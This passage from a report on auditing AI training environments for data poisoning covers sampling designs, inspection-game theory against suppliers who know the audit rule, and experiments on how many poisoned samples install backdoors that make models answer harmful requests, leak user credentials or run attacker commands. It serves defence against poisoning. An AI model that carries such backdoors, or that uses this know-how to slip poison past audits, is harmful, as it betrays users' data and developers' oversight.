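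Reading graders instead of tasks saves reviews only if the flaw is in the shared code. A grader may compare each attempt with an answer stored in the task's files. If an attacker changes 200 of those answers, the grader's code is still correct and a reviewer would pass it. So reading all the graders replaces only part of the task sample. With 1,500 reviews, an auditor could read all 500 graders and use the other 1,000 reviews on two tasks from each environment. If reviewers missed nothing, this would always catch the tampered grader, and would catch 200 altered answers in 200 different environments 87 percent of the time.

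If every coding task has its own tests, there may be nearly as many graders as tasks, and reading all the graders takes at least as much work as reading all the tasks. Code that many environments share, such as a library for running the tests, is worth reading in full whatever else the auditor does.

### Weighting the draw by training

A random draw from a list of tasks gives each one the same chance of review, but training doesn't use every task equally. Auditors handle a similar problem with monetary unit sampling, in which they draw individual units of money and examine the invoice or balance that contains each one. An invoice for €10,000 is a hundred times as likely to be picked as an invoice for €100, so auditors spend most of their effort on the items that could distort the accounts most. Survey statisticians call the general method sampling with probability proportional to size.

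In a training set, the natural measure of a task's size is how much training it drives, for example the number of times the model attempts it. A task's share of the training can differ a good deal from its share of the task list. *InSight-doc* (2026) describes a model trained to answer questions about long documents. The reinforcement learning file has 19,236 rows, of which 8,657, or 45 percent, are unanswerable questions. The developers wanted to train on fewer of these, so their sampler picks a data source according to set weights, then takes an unused row from it, restarting the source when it runs out. As a result, unanswerable questions make up only 14 percent of the training draws, and the average answerable row is drawn about five times as often as the average unanswerable one. An auditor who sampled rows evenly from the file would spend 45 percent of the reviews on unanswerable questions,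 far more than their share of the training.

Some developers weight tasks by difficulty. *Prioritized Replay for RL Post-training* (2026) describes a method that samples problems of medium difficulty more often than those the model always solves or always fails. Barber and Denain heard that developers might discard a task once the model passes it about 70 percent of the time. In both cases the weights depend on the model's performance, so nobody knows them exactly in advance.

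Repetition can make a poison's share of training much larger than its share of the task list. Suppose only 20 of the 100,000 tasks carry a poison, but training uses each of them ten times as often as any other task. They then account for 0.2 percent of training, as much as 200 ordinary tasks. If an auditor draws 1,500 tasks with equal probability, the chance of including a poisoned one is 26 percent. If the auditor weights the draw by use, the chance is 95 percent. Only experiments can settle whether ten passes over one poisoned task affect a model as much as one pass over ten different poisoned tasks.

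Taking the same number of tasks from every environment can distort the weights in another way. Suppose a training set has science environments with 80,000 tasks each and software environments with 2,000. If an auditor read ten tasks from every environment, each software task would be 40 times as likely to be reviewed as each science task. That may be right, but only if training relies heavily on software, which the auditor can't tell from the list alone.

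One way to get the sampling weights right is to sample during training. Each time the system draws a task, it can select the task for review with a small fixed probability, so a task used ten times is about ten times as likely to be reviewed as a task used once. A developer that wants to review tasks before training could estimate the weights from an earlier run or a trial with a smaller model, though the estimates will be somewhat off.

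Weighting the sample by use in one training run also neglects tasks that the run barely uses. If the developer keeps its environments for later models, as OpenAI reportedly does, a neglected task could matter a year later. A sensible plan therefore sets a minimum number of reviews for every stratum and allocates the rest by training use.

### Tasks or rollouts

Rollouts are far more numerous than tasks, but an auditor usually doesn't need to read many more of them, because the poisoned share is about the same. The attack on reinforcement learning by Guo and colleagues added 200 poisoned prompts to 10,000 clean coding tasks. Training went through the data five times (five epochs) and made eight attempts at each prompt each time, so every task, poisoned or clean, produced 40 rollouts. The poison was therefore 200 of 10,200 tasks and 8,000 of 408,000 rollouts, just under 2 percent of each.

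The poisoned share is the same among tasks and rollouts, so reviewers need the same sample size for either. About 150 random reviews give a 95 percent chance of including a poisoned item. The tables that IPPC publishes for plant inspectors give similar numbers. At a 2 percent infestation, an inspector needs 148 units from a lot of 10,000 and 149 from a lot of 200,000 or more. The researchers also added 200 poisoned prompts to a set of 8,000 mathematics tasks and to one of 13,000 science tasks. For the same chance of including one, reviewers need to read about 120 items for mathematics and 196 for science, whether tasks or rollouts.

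Reviewers have to draw the rollouts from the whole run because the 40 attempts at one task form a cluster. A reviewer who read all 40 attempts at each of four tasks would do 160 reviews and have less than an 8 percent chance of catching the poison.

The equality fails when training repeats some tasks more than others. A random rollout is then more likely to come from a task that training repeats often, so an auditor who samples rollouts doesn't need to weight the tasks separately. The equality also fails when the poison appears in only some of a task's rollouts. A model may find a flaw in a grader on one attempt and solve the task honestly on the next seven. If only one in eight rollouts of each poisoned task contained anything wrong, only 1,000 of the 8,000 in the coding example would help the auditor, who would need to review about 1,220 rollouts for the same 95 percent chance. If the poison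 is in the text of the task, as it was in this attack, every rollout that includes the text contains it.

Rollouts can still be the better choice if the task files look innocent. Let v be the share of a poisoned task's rollouts in which the poison is visible. A reviewer who reads one random rollout catches the poison with a probability proportional to v times the sensitivity for rollouts. For one random task, the corresponding quantity is simply the sensitivity for tasks. Rollouts therefore win, review for review, when

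v × s(rollout) > s(task)

Suppose reviewers recognise one poisoned task in ten from its files, while half of the rollouts of poisoned tasks contain visible signs and reviewers notice those signs half the time. With these invented figures, an auditor of the coding set would need about 1,500 task reviews or about 610 rollout reviews. A rollout may take more or less time to read than a task, so a developer should compare the hours as well as the number of reviews.

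An auditor who expects the poison only in rewarded rollouts can sample only those, which raises the share of the sample that could reveal it. The result then applies only to rewarded rollouts.

### The POSEIDON audit

*POSEIDON* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) includes a real example of a stratified audit. Its pipeline turned public scientific code from 7,110 repositories into 97,659 items of training material for models that do research. The paper calls each item an environment, but each has one task, a workspace, a reference solution and an evaluation script, so the sampling unit corresponds to a task as defined here. A language model had already checked every item and sent the failures back for revision. The human audit was meant to show whether the surviving items were scientifically valid, not to find sabotage.

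The researchers randomly drew 600 items for review, stratified by scientific discipline, task type and difficulty. They sampled each stratum in proportion to its size but took at least ten items from every non-empty combination of discipline and task type. With ten disciplines and four task types, that minimum could account for up to 400 of the 600 reviews.

Three auditors with a doctorate or equivalent research experience judged each item separately, and at least one of them came from the relevant field. They followed a written rubric and recorded their decisions before discussing disagreements, and a senior auditor settled any that remained. They did not see the language model's verdict, which might have swayed them. Separate checks ran the reference solution twice and confirmed that the evaluation script rejected at least two wrong answers.

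This is a careful design for measuring quality across disciplines. Even a field with few items gets some attention, though finding ten clean items in one stratum rules out only defect rates above about 26 percent there. The later section on field audits covers what the auditors found.

The same design would be fairly weak against a poison. If the sample were exactly proportional and the auditors missed nothing, they would catch at least one of 200 poisoned items 71 percent of the time, and at least one of ten 6 percent of the time. The researchers do not list the source repository among their strata, although an outsider could most easily tamper with many items together there. A repository produced about 14 items on average, and 600 items can come from at most 600 of the 7,110 repositories. So if somebody had poisoned everything from one average repository, the audit would have had about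 an 8 percent chance of drawing any of it. Sampling one item from every repository would require 7,110 items, nearly twelve times as many.

The collection also differs from the training data. The researchers trained the models on 64,477 successful rollouts by a stronger model, which is supervised learning, not reinforcement learning. At least a third of the 97,659 items therefore contributed nothing to training. In a test on 100 items at each difficulty level, the stronger model solved 94 percent of the easiest and 41 percent of the hardest, so hard items are probably underrepresented in the training data. An audit for poison would do better to sample from the 64,477 rollouts and read the task behind each one.

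## Audits against an attacker who knows the sampling rule

The formulas for random sampling give the chance of catching a poison in a fixed position, but an attacker who knows how the developer draws its sample will choose the position accordingly. A regular supplier can often work out the sampling rule, because it sees which environments prompt questions from reviewers and may have agreed to the audit terms in its contract. Game theorists model this situation as an inspection game, in which an inspector with limited resources checks whether another party follows a rule it might gain from breaking.

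### Inspection games

*Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) dates the first serious work on inspection games to the early 1960s, when the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of arms inspections. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements* (1962), Dresher, working at the RAND Corporation, considered an inspector who can examine only a fixed number of items or events, such as products from an assembly line or tremors that might be nuclear tests. The other side may tamper with the set to make detection less likely.

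*Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses of inspection games in accounting, insurance and environmental surveillance. It treats inspection as an extension of statistical hypothesis testing in which the inspected party may manipulate the data.

An audit of environments has two players, a developer and a supplier who may be hostile. The developer chooses which environments to review, and the supplier chooses whether to poison one and, if so, which. The supplier gains if the poison gets through and loses if reviewers find it. The developer prefers no attack to a caught poison, and a caught poison to a missed one. Avenhaus uses the same ordering for arms inspectors.

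If the developer always reviews its newest environments and the supplier knows this, the supplier can put the poison in an update to an older environment, and the audit will never find it. A rule of reviewing the largest environments fails in the same way, because the supplier can use a small one. Any fixed rule that covers fewer than all the environments leaves at least one that is certain not to be reviewed. The chance of catching an attacker who knows the rule is therefore zero, even if the developer reviews 499 of 500 environments.

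The developer can avoid this by choosing at random with set probabilities, which game theorists call a mixed strategy. With 200 reviews for 500 environments, the probabilities of review average 40 percent. At least one environment must have a probability of 40 percent or less, and an informed attacker will choose the one with the lowest. If all the environments are equally useful to the attacker, the developer does best by giving each a 40 percent probability, and knowing the rule then gives the attacker no advantage. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) finds the same for inspections spread over time. If a caught violator faces no penalty beyond having to stop, the inspector should make every possible set of inspection dates equally likely.

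The draw has to be unpredictable in practice. If a script uses the same random seed every quarter, it selects the same positions in the list each time, and a supplier who notices can predict which ones will be audited.

### When an attack stops paying

Let B be the attacker's gain if the audit misses the poison, and L the loss if reviewers catch it. With detection probability p, the attacker's expected gain is (1 − p)B − pL. It falls to zero or below when

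p ≥ B/(B + L)

The deterrence condition gives the chance of detection needed to deter an attacker. If the attacker would lose as much by being caught as they would gain by succeeding, 50 percent is enough. If they would lose nine times as much, 10 percent is enough. Avenhaus derives the same threshold for a state that might break an arms treaty, but expresses it as the maximum probability that inspectors miss the violation.

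If the attacker would lose something by being caught, an audit meant only to deter can be much smaller than one that has to detect a poison with near certainty. With 200 poisoned tasks in 100,000 and reviewers who miss nothing, a 95 percent chance of detection takes 1,485 reviews, a 50 percent chance takes about 345, and a 10 percent chance takes about 50. With ten poisoned tasks, the same chances take about 25,900, 6,700 and 1,050 reviews.

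Avenhaus applies the condition to ticket checks on public transport in Munich. A passenger without a ticket pays a fine if checked, so dodging the fare stops saving money on average when the chance of a check equals the fare divided by the fine. With an invented fare of €3 and fine of €60, inspectors would need to check one passenger in 20. The actual figures for Munich roughly met the condition, and in the model the fines then just cover the cost of the checks. Yet in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. One reason Avenhaus gives is that the checks weren't purely random, since habitual dodgers often recognised the inspectors before they could check tickets. Another is that the inspectors didn't take enough account of differences in how often and when passengers travel.

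Honest suppliers can also suffer from an audit. Suppose a reviewer mistakes an honest supplier's natural defect for sabotage with probability α, and the false accusation costs the supplier F. Honesty then has an expected cost of αF, so the gap between honesty and cheating narrows and the threshold rises to

p ≥ (B + αF)/(B + L)

If B and L are both 10, F is 5 and reviewers wrongly accuse one honest supplier in five, the developer needs a detection probability of 55 percent, up from 50 percent without false accusations. The calculation rearranges a condition in Avenhaus, who also finds that when false alarms are possible, inspecting an honest party can only do harm. An inspector who expects honesty would therefore rather not inspect, which gives the other party a reason to cheat now and then. Avenhaus's remedy is for the inspector to announce its procedure in advance and stick to it. *Statistical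 Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) uses the same approach for inspections over time.

### A public rule and a secret draw

Announcing an audit rule can help the auditor more than the attacker. Maschler (1966), in *A price leadership method for solving the inspector's non‐constant‐sum game*, noticed that an inspector can openly say it will check at random with certain probabilities, but the other side can't openly threaten to break the rules because it has already promised to obey them.

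Von Stengel's version of the game shows how much an announcement is worth. Suppose a supplier makes two deliveries and the developer can audit only one. Reviewers catch any poison in a delivery they audit. The supplier gains 1 for a missed poison and loses 1 for a caught one. It can see whether the developer audited the first delivery.

If the developer tosses a coin to decide which delivery to audit, the supplier does better by waiting. Half the time the developer uses its audit on the first delivery, and the supplier can then poison the second at no risk, for an expected gain of 1/2. Von Stengel's solution is to audit the first delivery with probability 1/3 and otherwise audit the second. Poisoning the first delivery then has an expected gain of 2/3 − 1/3 = 1/3. Waiting also yields 1/3, because one time in three the second delivery goes unaudited.

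The developer should use these probabilities whether or not it announces them, but a binding announcement changes what the supplier does. Suppose a caught poison harms the developer half as much as a missed one. Without a binding announcement, the supplier poisons the first delivery with probability 2/3, and the developer's expected loss is 2/3 of the loss from a missed poison. With a binding announcement, the supplier leaves the first delivery clean, and the expected loss falls to 1/3 of the loss from a missed poison.

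At these probabilities the supplier is indifferent between poisoning the first delivery and waiting, so the developer can make waiting the better choice by auditing the first delivery very slightly more often. Unless the developer has committed to this, the supplier has no reason to believe it will do so, because a developer who expected a clean first delivery would rather save its audit for the second.

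A fixed number of audits still has a serious weakness. In von Stengel's game, the supplier behaves as long as the developer has audits left and cheats at every opportunity once they have run out. He suggests that a treaty could set an overall frequency of inspection instead of a number. In the example, the developer could give each delivery an independent 50 percent chance of an audit. The developer would still do one audit on average, but the supplier's expected gain from poisoning either delivery would be zero. The developer has to be ready to pay for two audits, which it will need one time in four.

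The supplier also has to believe the announced audit rate. Von Stengel describes an inspector who uses a roulette wheel or similar device with a verifiable probability. A developer could agree with its suppliers to pick the sample using a public random number, such as a lottery result, published after the delivery deadline. Nobody could know the sample before delivery, and anyone could confirm afterwards that the developer followed the rule.

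Airport and airline security has used similar methods. In a Stackelberg security game, the defender commits to a random patrol schedule, and the attacker studies it before choosing a target. *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games* (Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues, 2011) names two major applications, at Los Angeles airport and in the US Federal Air Marshal Service. It also notes that a defender may not know how much the attacker can observe.

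Guo, An and colleagues (2017) think that the standard approach overestimates what attackers can observe. *Comparing Strategic Secrecy and Stackelberg Commitment in Security Games* studies a defender who disguises some of her resources. A developer could likewise announce a minimum review rate and do some further reviews in secret. The secret reviews might catch an attacker but couldn't deter one who doesn't know about them. It would be unwise to make the whole audit depend on secrecy, since a former reviewer could reveal how it works.

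In audit games, the auditor also chooses the punishment. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) uses the example of a hospital that checks whether employees have looked at patients' records without good reason. The hospital announces the probability of an audit for each record and the size of the punishment. Heavy fines also hurt the hospital by making employees fearful and less productive, so the model lowers the hospital's payoff for setting a heavier punishment, even if it catches no one. Similarly, if a developer demands ruinous penalties, careful suppliers might refuse to sign or charge more.

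Blocki and colleagues want an audit to work even if the attacker knows the whole procedure, just as a good cipher stays secure when its algorithm is public. In an audit of environments, only the outcome of the random draw needs to stay secret.

### Environments of unequal value

Giving every environment an equal chance of review is the best rule only if an attacker values them all equally. Suppose a developer has 500 environments and can review 200. A poison is worth 4 to an attacker in any of 100 environments, perhaps those that teach the model to write security code, and 1 in any of the other 400. The attacker will poison one environment, reviewers catch any poison they read, and a caught attacker gains nothing but faces no other penalty.

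Under uniform review, each environment has a 40 percent chance of selection. The attacker chooses one of the valuable ones, which has a 60 percent chance of escaping review, so the attacker's expected gain is 4 × 0.6 = 2.4.

The developer can lower this by moving reviews to the valuable class. Let q₁ be the chance of review in the valuable class and q₂ the chance in the ordinary one. The attacker's expected gain is 4(1 − q₁) in the first case and 1 − q₂ in the second. As long as one is larger, the attacker will choose that class, and the developer should move reviews towards it. The best plan therefore makes the two equal. Call the common value V. Then q₁ = 1 − V/4 and q₂ = 1 − V, and the budget requires

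100(1 − V/4) + 400(1 − V) = 200

This gives V = 300/425, or 0.71. The developer reviews 82 percent of the valuable environments (about 82 reviews) and 29 percent of the others (about 118). The attacker's expected gain falls from 2.4 to 0.71 with the same number of reviews. Avenhaus reports the same principle in arms control, where inspectors should put more effort into the groups in which a violator would gain more.

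The plan can also deter an attacker who has less to lose from being caught. If a caught attacker loses L, attacking a valuable environment has no expected gain once q₁ reaches 4/(4 + L), and attacking an ordinary one has none once q₂ reaches 1/(1 + L). With L = 2, these thresholds are two thirds and one third, and meeting them takes exactly 200 reviews. Uniform review would deter the attacker only if L were at least 6.

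If reviewers recognise a poison only half the time, one review of every valuable environment still leaves the attacker an expected gain of 4 × 0.5, or 2. An ordinary environment is worth only 1 to the attacker even if nobody reviews it, so the developer should move the other 100 reviews to a second reading of the valuable environments. If the two readers miss poisons independently, the expected gain from a valuable environment falls to 1, the same as from an unreviewed ordinary one. If they tend to miss the same poisons, it stays close to 2. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (2026) derives audit policies under pessimistic assumptions about how cheaters respond but leaves imperfect checks as an open problem, so a developer with unreliable reviewers has to work out its audit plan case by case.

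The plan also assumes that any reviewer can read any environment. In *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (2014), each auditor can check only some of the targets, as when a manager audits only her own staff. If the developer's security experts have time for only 60 reviews, they cover 60 percent of the valuable class, and the attacker expects 1.6. No allocation of the other 140 reviews can reduce that. To lower it, the developer would have to hire or train more people who can judge security code.

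### Delivery before the draw

The calculations in the two-class example assume that the supplier commits to its files before the developer draws the sample. If the supplier learns the draw first, random selection is no better than a fixed rule, because the supplier can put a poison in one of the about 18 valuable environments that are certain to escape review, where it is worth the full 4.

The developer should therefore draw the sample only after delivery, and then review it. At the deadline, it takes a complete copy of every environment and records a fingerprint of the files, a short code that changes if anyone alters them. It then generates the random number. It uses its own copies for both review and training, rather than a live version on the supplier's servers, because a supplier that could edit an environment after the draw could repair the ones under review or poison the others.

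The reviewers' behaviour can reveal which environments they drew. If they ask the supplier for a password to one environment while the supplier can still change the others, the supplier learns something about which ones they aren't reading. The developer can avoid this by asking for all the access it needs at delivery and holding its questions until the review is over.

Some environments can't be delivered in full before the draw, for example because the supplier hosts the workspace or generates new tasks during training. The developer can still sample those tasks as they arrive, as long as it stores each one before deciding whether to review it.

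### Testing the assumptions

Somebody who tampers with an open repository under a false name has little to lose, and a government may not care if a front company is exposed. As L approaches zero, the threshold B/(B + L) approaches 1, so no partial audit can deter such an attacker. The audit still lowers the chance of success. The plan with 82 and 29 percent cut the attacker's expected gain by 70 percent even though it assumed no penalty. In practice L is seldom zero, because a discovered attacker also loses the access the attack relied on, which may have taken years to get.

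The developer doesn't know what a poison is worth to the attacker, but it can base the plan on the harm to itself instead. If 4 and 1 measure the damage to the developer, the expected damage from a single poisoned environment under the plan is 0.71 in either class, whatever the attacker wants. The developer may still misjudge the harm. The table shows the highest expected damage if the developer designs the plan for a value of 4 in sensitive environments but the true value is different.

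| True value of the 100 sensitive environments | Plan designed for a value of 4 | Best plan for the true value | Uniform review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 1.20 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.40 |
| 8 | 1.41 | 0.73 | 4.80 |

Overestimating the value of the sensitive class adds little to the expected damage. Underestimating it by half doubles the expected damage, though this is still far better than uniform review. A developer who is unsure should therefore choose the higher estimate for the environments it worries about. Leaving an environment out of the sensitive class is a harder mistake to guard against, because a valuable environment among the 400 has only a 29 percent chance of review.

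Suppliers usually deliver more than once, so they can learn from earlier audits. They may count the audits, or include harmless flaws to see which ones reviewers report. If the developer draws the sample for each delivery independently, past draws don't help a supplier predict the next one. The supplier can still learn what reviewers tend to miss, so the developer has reason to vary the reviewers and to say little about how they found a flaw.

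The developer also doesn't know how many attacks a supplier has already carried out or still plans. In von Stengel's game, the inspector's best plan doesn't depend on these numbers, as long as the penalty for each violation is proportional to what that violation would have gained. Repetition does help the auditor against an attacker who needs many successes. If each poisoned delivery has a 10 percent chance of being detected, an attacker who poisons ten has a 65 percent chance of being caught at least once, compared with 10 percent for an attacker who needs to poison only one.

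A supplier caught poisoning a delivery can lose its future business, but it has less of that to lose as the contract nears its end. Suppose each later delivery is worth 1 in profit to the supplier and a successful poison is worth 5. With ten deliveries left, the deterrence condition requires a detection probability of 5/15, or 33 percent. With one left it requires 83 percent, and at the last delivery no partial audit is enough. The developer can audit the last deliveries more heavily or make sure the supplier still has something to lose after them, for example by holding back part of the payment.

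## Experiments on how many poisoned samples are enough

The number of items an audit must sample depends heavily on k, the number of poisoned items an attacker needs. Researchers estimate k by poisoning a training set, training a model on it and testing whether the model misbehaves when the trigger appears. In some experiments a handful of poisoned examples was enough, and in others 50,000 poisoned documents had almost no effect. An auditor needs to know what makes k high or low, and whether it grows with the size of the training set.

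### Larger training sets and the same count

Souly and colleagues ran the largest test of whether the number of poisoned samples needed grows with the size of the model and its training set. They pretrained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, or weights. Larger models got more text, and the training sets ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. They also trained the two smallest sizes on half and double the usual amount of text. The researchers mixed in 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, which taught the model to write gibberish after the trigger. They ran every combination with three random seeds, the starting numbers that make otherwise identical runs come out differently.

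The backdoor worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents and did not work with 100. The measure of success was perplexity, which is higher the less predictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger already means noticeably worse text, and the models with 250 or 500 poisoned documents ended training with rises above 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the tokens for the 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016 percent for the 13-billion-parameter model, but this difference of about 22 times had no visible effect on the outcome.

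They repeated the test on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, by resuming its pretraining partway and teaching it to switch from English to German. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1 to 5 percent, but the attack's success depended on how many poisoned samples the model had seen. The attack needed more samples only when the researchers packed many of them into the same batch, the group of examples used for one update of the weights. They suspect the attack needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data.

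Fine-tuning gave the same pattern. The researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to answer harmful requests when the trigger was present. They varied the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and ran each condition five times. This hundredfold increase made very little difference, and the same was true for GPT-3.5 Turbo, which they trained through OpenAI's fine-tuning service.

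The evidence for reinforcement learning covers a narrower range of sizes. The attack by Guo and colleagues also made models answer harmful requests, with 200 poisoned prompts among 8,000 to 13,000 clean tasks. They tested five open models of 3 to 14 billion parameters on mathematics, science and code. The models gave harmful answers to 9 to 25 percent of triggered requests before training, and to 60 to 76 percent after training with the poisoned prompts. After training on the clean tasks alone, the rate was 11 to 26 percent.

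They also trained each model on only the 200 poisoned prompts. In all 15 comparisons, the success rate was within four percentage points of the rate for the mixed set, so adding thousands of clean tasks had hardly reduced the poison's effect. In further runs, they varied the amount of clean data while keeping the poison fixed, and the success rate again stayed similar.

In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) varied the numbers of poisoned and clean examples separately in 161 fine-tuning runs on Qwen3-4B, an open model with 4 billion parameters. The poison taught an agent, a model that acts by calling software tools, to leak the user's credentials while it did the requested work. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples installed the backdoor, even when those examples made up almost half of the data, and success became common from about 1,000. The share of poison in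 the data did not predict the result. But the runs used only 795 to 3,181 clean examples, so they don't show whether 1,000 poisoned examples would still work among 100,000 clean ones.

Muhamed, Diab and colleagues (2026), in *Pick Your Poison*, found a partial exception at a very small scale. They fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 models on 100 to 1,000 clean examples and two to nine poisoned ones. When they doubled the clean data and kept the same poison, the attack's success rate fell to zero if each update used the whole dataset. With the small batches developers normally use, the same poison still reached 71 percent with some random seeds. A few poisoned examples may therefore be near the point where dilution starts to matter.

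Overall, the experiments support the view that a poison needs a fixed number of samples to work, rather than a fixed share of the data. The evidence is strong for simple behaviours in pretraining and fine-tuning, moderate for reinforcement learning and weak for agents.

### Why the counts differ

One reason is the behaviour that the poison has to teach. Writing gibberish is a crude behaviour that a model can show in any text, whereas an agent that leaks credentials has to call a tool correctly, still complete the user's request and not mention the extra step.

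Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, tested a still harder attack, in which poisoned pretraining text has to make the finished agent run an attacker's command. They trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch, then gave each ordinary clean training as a command-line agent. With 0.1 percent of the pretraining text poisoned, or roughly 500,000 documents, one kind of trigger made the largest model run the command on 92.7 percent of test prompts, and another kind did so on 10.5 percent.

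Smaller doses mostly failed. The table gives the results after all the clean training.

| Poisoned documents | Runs | Prompts that set off the command |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 5 | 0% in every run |
| 2,500 | 4 | 0%, 0%, 0.1% and 1.4% |
| 50,000 | 3 | 0.6%, 0.8% and 20.8% |

These figures are generous, because Hu and colleagues count a prompt as a success if the model produces the command at least once in 32 tries. In the run with 20.8 percent, the command appeared in 2.2 percent of individual tries. Each run used a single seed, so the 20.8 percent may be luck. That run used a 1.7-billion-parameter model. Three models of the same size, trained on a larger set of text with about ten times as many poisoned documents, ended between 0.3 and 9.4 percent for the same kind of trigger.

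The two studies also used poisoned documents of different lengths. Those of Souly and colleagues averaged 1,680 tokens, while the rates and counts that Hu and colleagues report imply about 200. At those lengths, 250 of the longer documents contain as many tokens as about 2,100 of the shorter ones. Comparing by tokens narrows the gap between the two studies but doesn't close it, since 2,500 of the shorter documents had almost no effect.

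The number of poisoned samples needed also depends on the stage of training. Souly and colleagues tested their pretrained models without further training, whereas Hu and colleagues needed the backdoor to carry over from ordinary text to the conversation format of an agent. In supervised fine-tuning, where the model learns to imitate example answers, an attacker can supply the harmful answer directly, but in reinforcement learning the model has to produce that answer before the grader can reward it. Guo and colleagues found that, on a 3-billion-parameter model, 50 examples in supervised fine-tuning worked about as well as 200 prompts in reinforcement learning, with success rates of 67 and 69 percent.

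The supervised backdoor needed fewer poisoned examples than the one from reinforcement learning, but it was also narrower. On kinds of harmful behaviour that the poison had not covered, it succeeded 27 percent of the time, barely above the original model's 22 percent, while the reinforcement learning backdoor succeeded 82 percent of the time. Even with 200 examples, the supervised backdoor reached only 39 percent. An auditor who uses the lower count is therefore planning for a weaker attack.

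The experiments also differ in how often the model sees each poisoned item. Pretraining usually goes through the text once. The standard recipe of Pallakonda and colleagues goes through the data twice, and the main tests of Muhamed and colleagues went through it 50 or 100 times. Nine poisoned examples seen 100 times each amount to 900 exposures, which makes the gap between nine and 750 look smaller.

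Repeating one poisoned example can't fully replace using different ones. When Muhamed and colleagues trained a model to refuse harmless requests, four different examples, chosen one by one for their effect, gave 76 percent success, while four copies of the best single example gave zero. An auditor who weights tasks by how often training uses them may therefore overestimate the risk from a single task that is repeated many times. But this was one small experiment in supervised fine-tuning, and repeated attempts at a task in reinforcement learning produce different rollouts, so it is too weak to justify dropping the weighting.

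### Choosing the samples

Researchers usually pick the poisoned examples at random from a pool of candidates. Muhamed and colleagues tested whether the choice matters by varying which examples they used while keeping their number, the model, the clean data and the trigger fixed. Across three target behaviours, the attack's success rate ranged from 3 to 80 percent.

In their larger tests, with 900 or 1,000 clean examples, random sets of five to nine poisoned examples succeeded on average 20, 29 and 34 percent of the time for the three behaviours. Sets that the researchers selected using about 1,500 small trial runs reached 80, 69 and 58 percent. In an agent test with Qwen3-4B, two selected examples made a shopping agent buy a particular product in 91 percent of cases, whereas Pallakonda and colleagues needed at least 750 examples to install their backdoor in a model of the same family. The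 two results don't conflict, because the behaviours and training recipes differ, but they show that no single count applies to all agent backdoors.

Most published counts are therefore estimates for an attacker who doesn't select the poisoned samples, and one who selects them carefully could need fewer. The 200 prompts in the reinforcement learning attack are an exception, because Guo and colleagues selected them from a larger pool. When they left out one of their selection steps, the success rate on one set of harmful requests fell from 59 to 9 percent, compared with 2 percent for the original model.

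Selection is harder for an attacker who doesn't know which model the developer will train. Muhamed and colleagues tested sets of poisoned samples selected for Llama on nine other models. For two of the behaviours, the selected sets beat the best of ten random sets on six of the nine models, and for the third, on four. An outside supplier could probably gain something from trial runs on an open model, but less than the headline figures.

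Near the threshold, an attacker also can't reliably predict whether a poison will work. Pallakonda and colleagues ran one combination of poisoned and clean examples there with four random seeds, and the attack's success rate ranged from 23 to 99.7 percent. The training loss, the usual measure of how well a model fits its data, was almost identical in all four runs. An attacker with only one attempt would want to plant well over the threshold number of poisoned samples, which makes an audit more likely to sample one. A malicious vendor that sells the same environments to several developers gets several attempts and can accept a lower chance of success on each.

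The studies also set different standards for success. Pallakonda and colleagues count a backdoor as installed only if it works at least 90 percent of the time. By that standard, the reinforcement learning attack failed on every model, and so did almost every set of examples in *Pick Your Poison*. But a backdoor that works 60 percent of the time would still worry a developer, so the number of poisoned samples needed to meet the 90 percent standard is too high for planning an audit.

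### Whether later training removes a backdoor

An auditor could worry less about poison in early training data if later clean training removed it. *Malice in Agentland* (Boisvert, Puri and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it does, using agents that use tools and browse the web. In one version of the attack, the attacker controls only part of the environments in which a stronger model works. Developers then train a smaller model on the stronger model's rollouts, some of which are poisoned. The tool tasks had 200 poisoned rollouts out of 4,000, and the web tasks had 1,242 out of 54,000.

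Boisvert and colleagues found that, across the attacks they tested, a small number of poisoned demonstrations was enough to make an agent leak confidential user information more than 80 percent of the time. They then applied reinforcement learning that rewarded the agent for completing its tasks. The agent got better at the tasks but kept the backdoor. This would be expected if the trigger never appeared during the later training, because the grader would then have had no hidden behaviour to penalise.

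The strongest backdoor of Hu and colleagues was just as durable. In the 4-billion-parameter model it worked on 92.0 percent of prompts after supervised fine-tuning, 91.3 percent after training on human preferences and 92.7 percent after reinforcement learning. Weaker backdoors faded somewhat. In the lucky run with 50,000 documents, the success rate fell from 30.1 to 20.8 percent over the same stages. But the reinforcement learning used only 200 tasks, so these results are weak evidence about a run with tens of thousands.

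Long training on clean text may weaken a backdoor more. After teaching Pythia to switch languages, Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text for at least 1,700 steps, and the backdoor slowly weakened. The speed varied with how they had mixed in the poison, but they could not explain the pattern from three cases. Developers can't yet count on later training to remove the effects of a missed poison, so they should audit material for early training runs as carefully as material for the last one.

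### From counts to audit sizes

For each poison count, the table gives the number of random reviews needed for a 95 percent chance of drawing at least one poisoned task. It uses the detection formula and assumes that reviewers recognise every poison they read. The counts are rounded from the experimental results: 50 for supervised fine-tuning on harmful requests, 200 for reinforcement learning, 250 for gibberish in pretraining and 1,000 for agents that leak credentials.

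| Poisoned tasks (k) | Share of tasks to review | Reviews in a set of 10,000 | Reviews in a set of 100,000 | Reviews in a set of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 580 | 5,800 | 58,200 |
| 200 | 1.5% | 148 | 1,485 | 14,900 |
| 250 | 1.2% | 118 | 1,190 | 11,900 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 29 | 298 | 2,990 |

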